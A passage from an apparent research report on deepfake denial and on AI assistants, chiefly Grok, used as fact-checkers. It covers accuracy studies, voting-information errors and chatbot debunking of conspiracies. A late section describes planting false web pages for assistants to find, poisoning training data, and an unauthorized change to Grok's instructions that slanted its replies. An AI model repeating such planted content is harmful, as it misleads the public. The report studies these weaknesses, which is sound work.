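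A similar accusation followed the outbreak of the Iran war. Rumors spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died, and PolitiFact found signs of AI in a video that seemed to show him lying in rubble. Netanyahu gave a video press conference on March 12, 2026. Users shared a freeze-frame in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers, and concluded that the whole video was AI-generated. Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, checked the full official video and found five fingers and a shadow. BOOM reports that Grok nevertheless described the footage to users as AI-generated.

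Counting fingers used to be a good way to catch a fake, but it now does harm when people apply it to a blurry frame of a genuine video. Netanyahu eventually posted a "proof of life" video. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli calls verifying everything "incredibly exhausting" and says not everyone has the means to do it.

Correctors could answer both accusations because the accusers had pointed to a particular recording. Vaguer claims are harder to test. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated imagery but did not identify the images. Fakes may well have circulated, but without examples nobody can check the accusation, and it casts doubt on genuine footage too.

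Denying that a recording is real can be useful even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court could call a video fake just to delay the case or force an expensive dispute between experts.

### Whether warnings make people doubt real footage

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) warns, as Chesney and Citron did, that teaching people about deepfakes can lead them to question legitimate content. The evidence is still limited. Grohmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme in which warnings about misinformation lowered the credibility of news in general, but that result is about news, not recordings.

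Grohmann and colleagues asked participants to rate how manipulated the genuine clips seemed, from 1 (not at all) to 7, with 4 meaning undecided. Those who had read the apology gave average ratings of 4.1 for one clip and 3.3 for the other. This suggests that many people were unsure about a real video even though the person in it had apparently confirmed it was genuine. But the researchers had defined deepfakes for all participants just before asking, which may have worked as a warning.

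False denials did not reduce trust in the media in the German experiment, and in the American experiments they reduced it only in comparison with an apology.

When fakes are rare, viewers who look for them can doubt many genuine videos for each fake they catch. If 100 of every 10,000 videos in a feed were AI fakes, and viewers judged them as the volunteers in Shykula and colleagues' study did, they would catch 53 fakes and doubt 2,376 genuine videos, or about 45 for every fake caught. Ordinary viewers are not looking for fakes, so they would doubt fewer genuine videos but also catch fewer fakes.

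Some people may pay little attention to the recording itself when deciding whether to believe it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, that an Israeli news presenter had posted in March 2024. Only about 10 percent of the comments mentioned AI. Commenters mostly distrusted the post because it clashed with their politics. Teaching them to spot glitches would probably have changed few of their minds.

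Fact-checkers can avoid some of the damage by saying which file is fake and pointing to the real ones, as Lead Stories did after the attack on Riyadh's airport.

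## AI assistants as fact-checkers

People increasingly ask AI assistants whether a claim is true. On X, they can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers publicly underneath. This could weaken premise 5 of the content model, which holds that checking takes people time. An answer arrives within about a minute and takes the user almost no effort, and nobody has to decide whether the claim is worth investigating. Fact-checkers may never look into a false report about one town's bridge, but any resident can ask Grok about it.

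### What people ask Grok

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests that users on X sent to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two assistants. A later version of the paper gives a total of 1.56 million requests.

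For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and looked up the Community Notes on the same posts. Nine in ten of the requests Grok answered were about whether a stated claim was true, and 5 percent were about whether a picture or video was authentic. War and geopolitics was the most common subject they could identify, just ahead of politics. Up to a quarter of the requests may have been rhetorical, since some users tag Grok to mock the person who posted.

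| | Grok's answers | Published Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 29,294 questioned posts covered | At least 83 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Median wait after a user's question | 59 seconds | 7.3 hours |
| Can confirm that a post is true | Yes | No |

The last row matters because users often doubt things that are true. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51 percent of the posts true. X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, and professional fact-checkers rate only about 8 percent of the claims they check as true. In an emergency, doubting a real warning can harm people, as when the Chilean authorities doubted the 2010 tsunami warning.

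The 51 percent figure relies on Grok's own verdicts. Wack and Warren checked a sample of them with Perplexity, which agreed with 84 percent of the "true" verdicts and 80 percent of the "false" ones that it could resolve. At least one of the two assistants was therefore wrong on nearly one in five of those posts.

Even a quick answer can come too late if users are slow to ask. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after X built Grok into the site in March 2025. Users who wanted to verify a post asked a median of six hours after it appeared. In the earlier example, 77 percent of the slow rumor's shares would still be to come at that point, but only 13 percent of the fast rumor's.

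Few people see the answers. The median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts, so it mostly informed the person who had asked, much like a denial from a bystander with few followers. X now also limits Grok's answers to paying subscribers when demand is high, as it is likely to be during a disaster.

The questions can help other people who correct rumors, though. Indicator runs a public tracker of the posts that attract the most questions, because a cluster of questions suggests that a post is newsworthy or false. The tracker resembles the rumor-finding software that Starbird planned in 2016.

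### How well the answers match human verdicts

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3 percent of the time. That gap is too small to be meaningful with so few posts. But an earlier version of the paper reported 54.5 and 64.0 percent, a significant gap, so it is unclear whether Grok agrees with a fact-checker as often as another fact-checker would. The low agreement among the fact-checkers also suggests that many of the posts were hard to judge.

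Assistants broadly agree with Community Notes too, although in one comparison Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts that notes had called misleading. Some of these conflicts aren't real disagreements. Wack and Warren found that 37 percent of the published notes on posts Grok judged true added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

Note writers also cite AI assistants as evidence. Chrysidis and colleagues found that Grok was the AI system named most often in notes about misleading pictures and videos, accounting for 46.8 percent of such mentions for images and 39.4 percent for videos. In some of these mentions, the writer blames a tool for making the fake, but in many, the writer links to Grok's replies or to a conversation with an assistant as proof that a picture is synthetic.

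Grok's judgment of whether an image is AI-made is weak evidence. Chrysidis and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast on equal numbers of AI-made and genuine images. It identified 52 percent of the AI images, but only 46 percent of those from late 2025, and wrongly flagged 21 percent of the genuine images. At the overall rates and with the same equal mix, an image Grok labels AI-made has a 71 percent chance of being AI-made, and one it labels real has a 62 percent chance of being real, compared with 50 percent for a random guess. Grok received only the image in these tests, and it may do better on X if it can find an older copy or a news report.

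### Settled claims and breaking news

Assistants do best when someone has already established and published the facts. Full Fact asked several chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its articles on them. After publication, Grok and one of Google's Gemini models used Full Fact's work to answer correctly that some images of Earth were AI-made. Two other Gemini models kept giving the wrong answer.

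Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends connecting assistants to a database of checked evidence. It also warns that most of the claims tested were old, so results on breaking news could be worse.

An assistant searching the web in the first hour of an emergency may find only the rumor. Until WestJet denied the false hijacking rumor, for example, the right answer was that nobody had confirmed it. Grok seldom withholds judgment. In Wack and Warren's sample, it declined to judge 2 percent of the posts it answered about and gave a mixed verdict on 20 percent. Only 30 percent of its answers named a source or included a link, so most readers could not see whether a confident answer was based on any evidence.

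During four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people who turned to chatbots for verification encountered more falsehoods, according to The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025). Grok misidentified old footage of the airport in Khartoum, Sudan, as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

In June 2025, after Iran's retaliatory strikes on Israel, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that the uploader insisted the video was real and challenged users to check it with Grok. Grok contradicted the uploader, but it gave other users conflicting answers, sometimes within the same minute, and some of those answers treated the damage as real.

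It is hard to say how long errors like these stood. A newspaper can end an error by retracting the story, but Grok writes a new answer for each user. It can be right at 9:00 and wrong at 9:01, and the wrong reply stays under the post unless someone removes it. Correction lag therefore has no clear meaning for an assistant, and researchers would do better to measure what share of its answers about a claim are wrong in each hour. Newer versions still make mistakes, as Grok did after the Bondi attack and about Netanyahu's hand.

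Indicator advises against trusting Grok on any single piece of fast-moving news or conflict imagery, even though Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong.

### Wrong answers about voting

Assistants also make mistakes about rules that governments publish in advance, so missing sources can't explain every error. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR report of November 2, 2026 on an ongoing test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 percent of seven chatbots' answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline.

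Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the nonprofit ran part of the test through a developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the public website and got similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. In a separate test, NPR's reporters pressed five chatbots to say whom to vote for, and four eventually listed candidates. OpenAI said this did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Meta, whose assistant was also tested, pointed to its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which owns Grok, did not respond.

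Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a higher error rate from an earlier test by Forum AI, in which four chatbots made factual errors in nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections. The two tests used different questions, so the difference isn't evidence that chatbots improved.

Voters who avoid chatbots can also get things wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that people who researched political issues with chatbots learned about as much as people who used search engines. That finding covers only political issues, though, and voters who know the issues well can still miss a deadline.

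### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

Assistants have done much better at changing long-held false beliefs. In an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then had a three-round conversation with a version of GPT-4 that argued against the theory, while others discussed an unrelated subject with it. The debunking conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. The gain from Porter and colleagues' vaccine fact-checks had mostly faded after two weeks.

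One likely reason is that the model could answer each person's own arguments, which a fixed text cannot do. The model was also accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims sampled from the conversations as true and none as false.

Boissin, Costello and others (2025) tested 955 people in a follow-up that Bobek and colleagues cite. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories and other poorly supported ideas, with no clear difference between people who thought they were talking to an AI and people who thought they were talking to a human expert. The facts and arguments therefore seem to matter more than who people think is supplying them.

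These results may not carry over to a crisis. Conspiracy theories are usually old, so the model had years of published rebuttals to draw on, whereas a rumor about an evacuation route may have none. Participants also agreed to a long exchange, while a user on X usually gets one short reply. Assistants can also argue for falsehoods.

A fact-check that gives only a verdict can do harm. PsyPost describes an experiment in which participants judged 40 political headlines, half of them true, and some of the participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT. The fact-checks could lower trust in accurate headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false.

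### Planted pages, owners and shared mistakes

People who want an assistant to repeat a falsehood can publish pages for it to find. The Pravda network seems to aim at training data, which affects answers only once a company trains a new model. A page that an assistant finds in a web search can affect its answers much sooner. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, NPR reported that political campaigns and influence operations already write material for chatbots to repeat. The Star cites research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which ten leading chatbots were prone to repeating falsehoods, including Russian disinformation. In Full Fact's test, one chatbot supported a false claim involving London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, with links to fake news articles.

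Planting false pages should work best on subjects that few reliable outlets cover. A false page about a national election competes with thousands of genuine ones, but three false pages about a flooded valley might be all that an assistant can find. The database that the Stanford researchers favor would help with recurring hoaxes but do little about the flood, since nobody would have checked any claims about it yet.

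The second weakness is that an assistant's owner can change its answers for everyone at once, without telling users. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. That change was easy to notice because the claims were off topic, but a subtle slant on a few subjects would be much harder to find. If an owner altered the answers to 1 percent of questions, Grok's rate of agreement with Perplexity would fall by at most one percentage point.

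Suspicion of an assistant's owner also limits whom the assistant can correct. Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. When readers knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response to it split along party lines, but Perplexity's fact-checks caused no such split.

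The third weakness is that many people may rely on one system. If everyone in a flooded town asks the same assistant about a bridge, their agreement is no better evidence than that of the residents who all copied one neighbor, and if the assistant is wrong, nobody is left to object. Grok's conflicting answers about the airport video suggest that some users would still get the right answer.

On X, Grok's mistakes can also spread into other corrections. Both human note writers and X's AI note writer rely on Grok, and the people who rate their notes may ask it to check a doubtful source.

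Volunteers may also be leaving Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used earlier trends to estimate what would have happened to the program without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, Community Notes had fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than they projected. Other changes at X could explain part of the drop, and three months is a short period for judging a trend. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more questions to Grok were less likely to get a note. If Grok does replace volunteers, users will have fewer independent answers to compare with Grok's.
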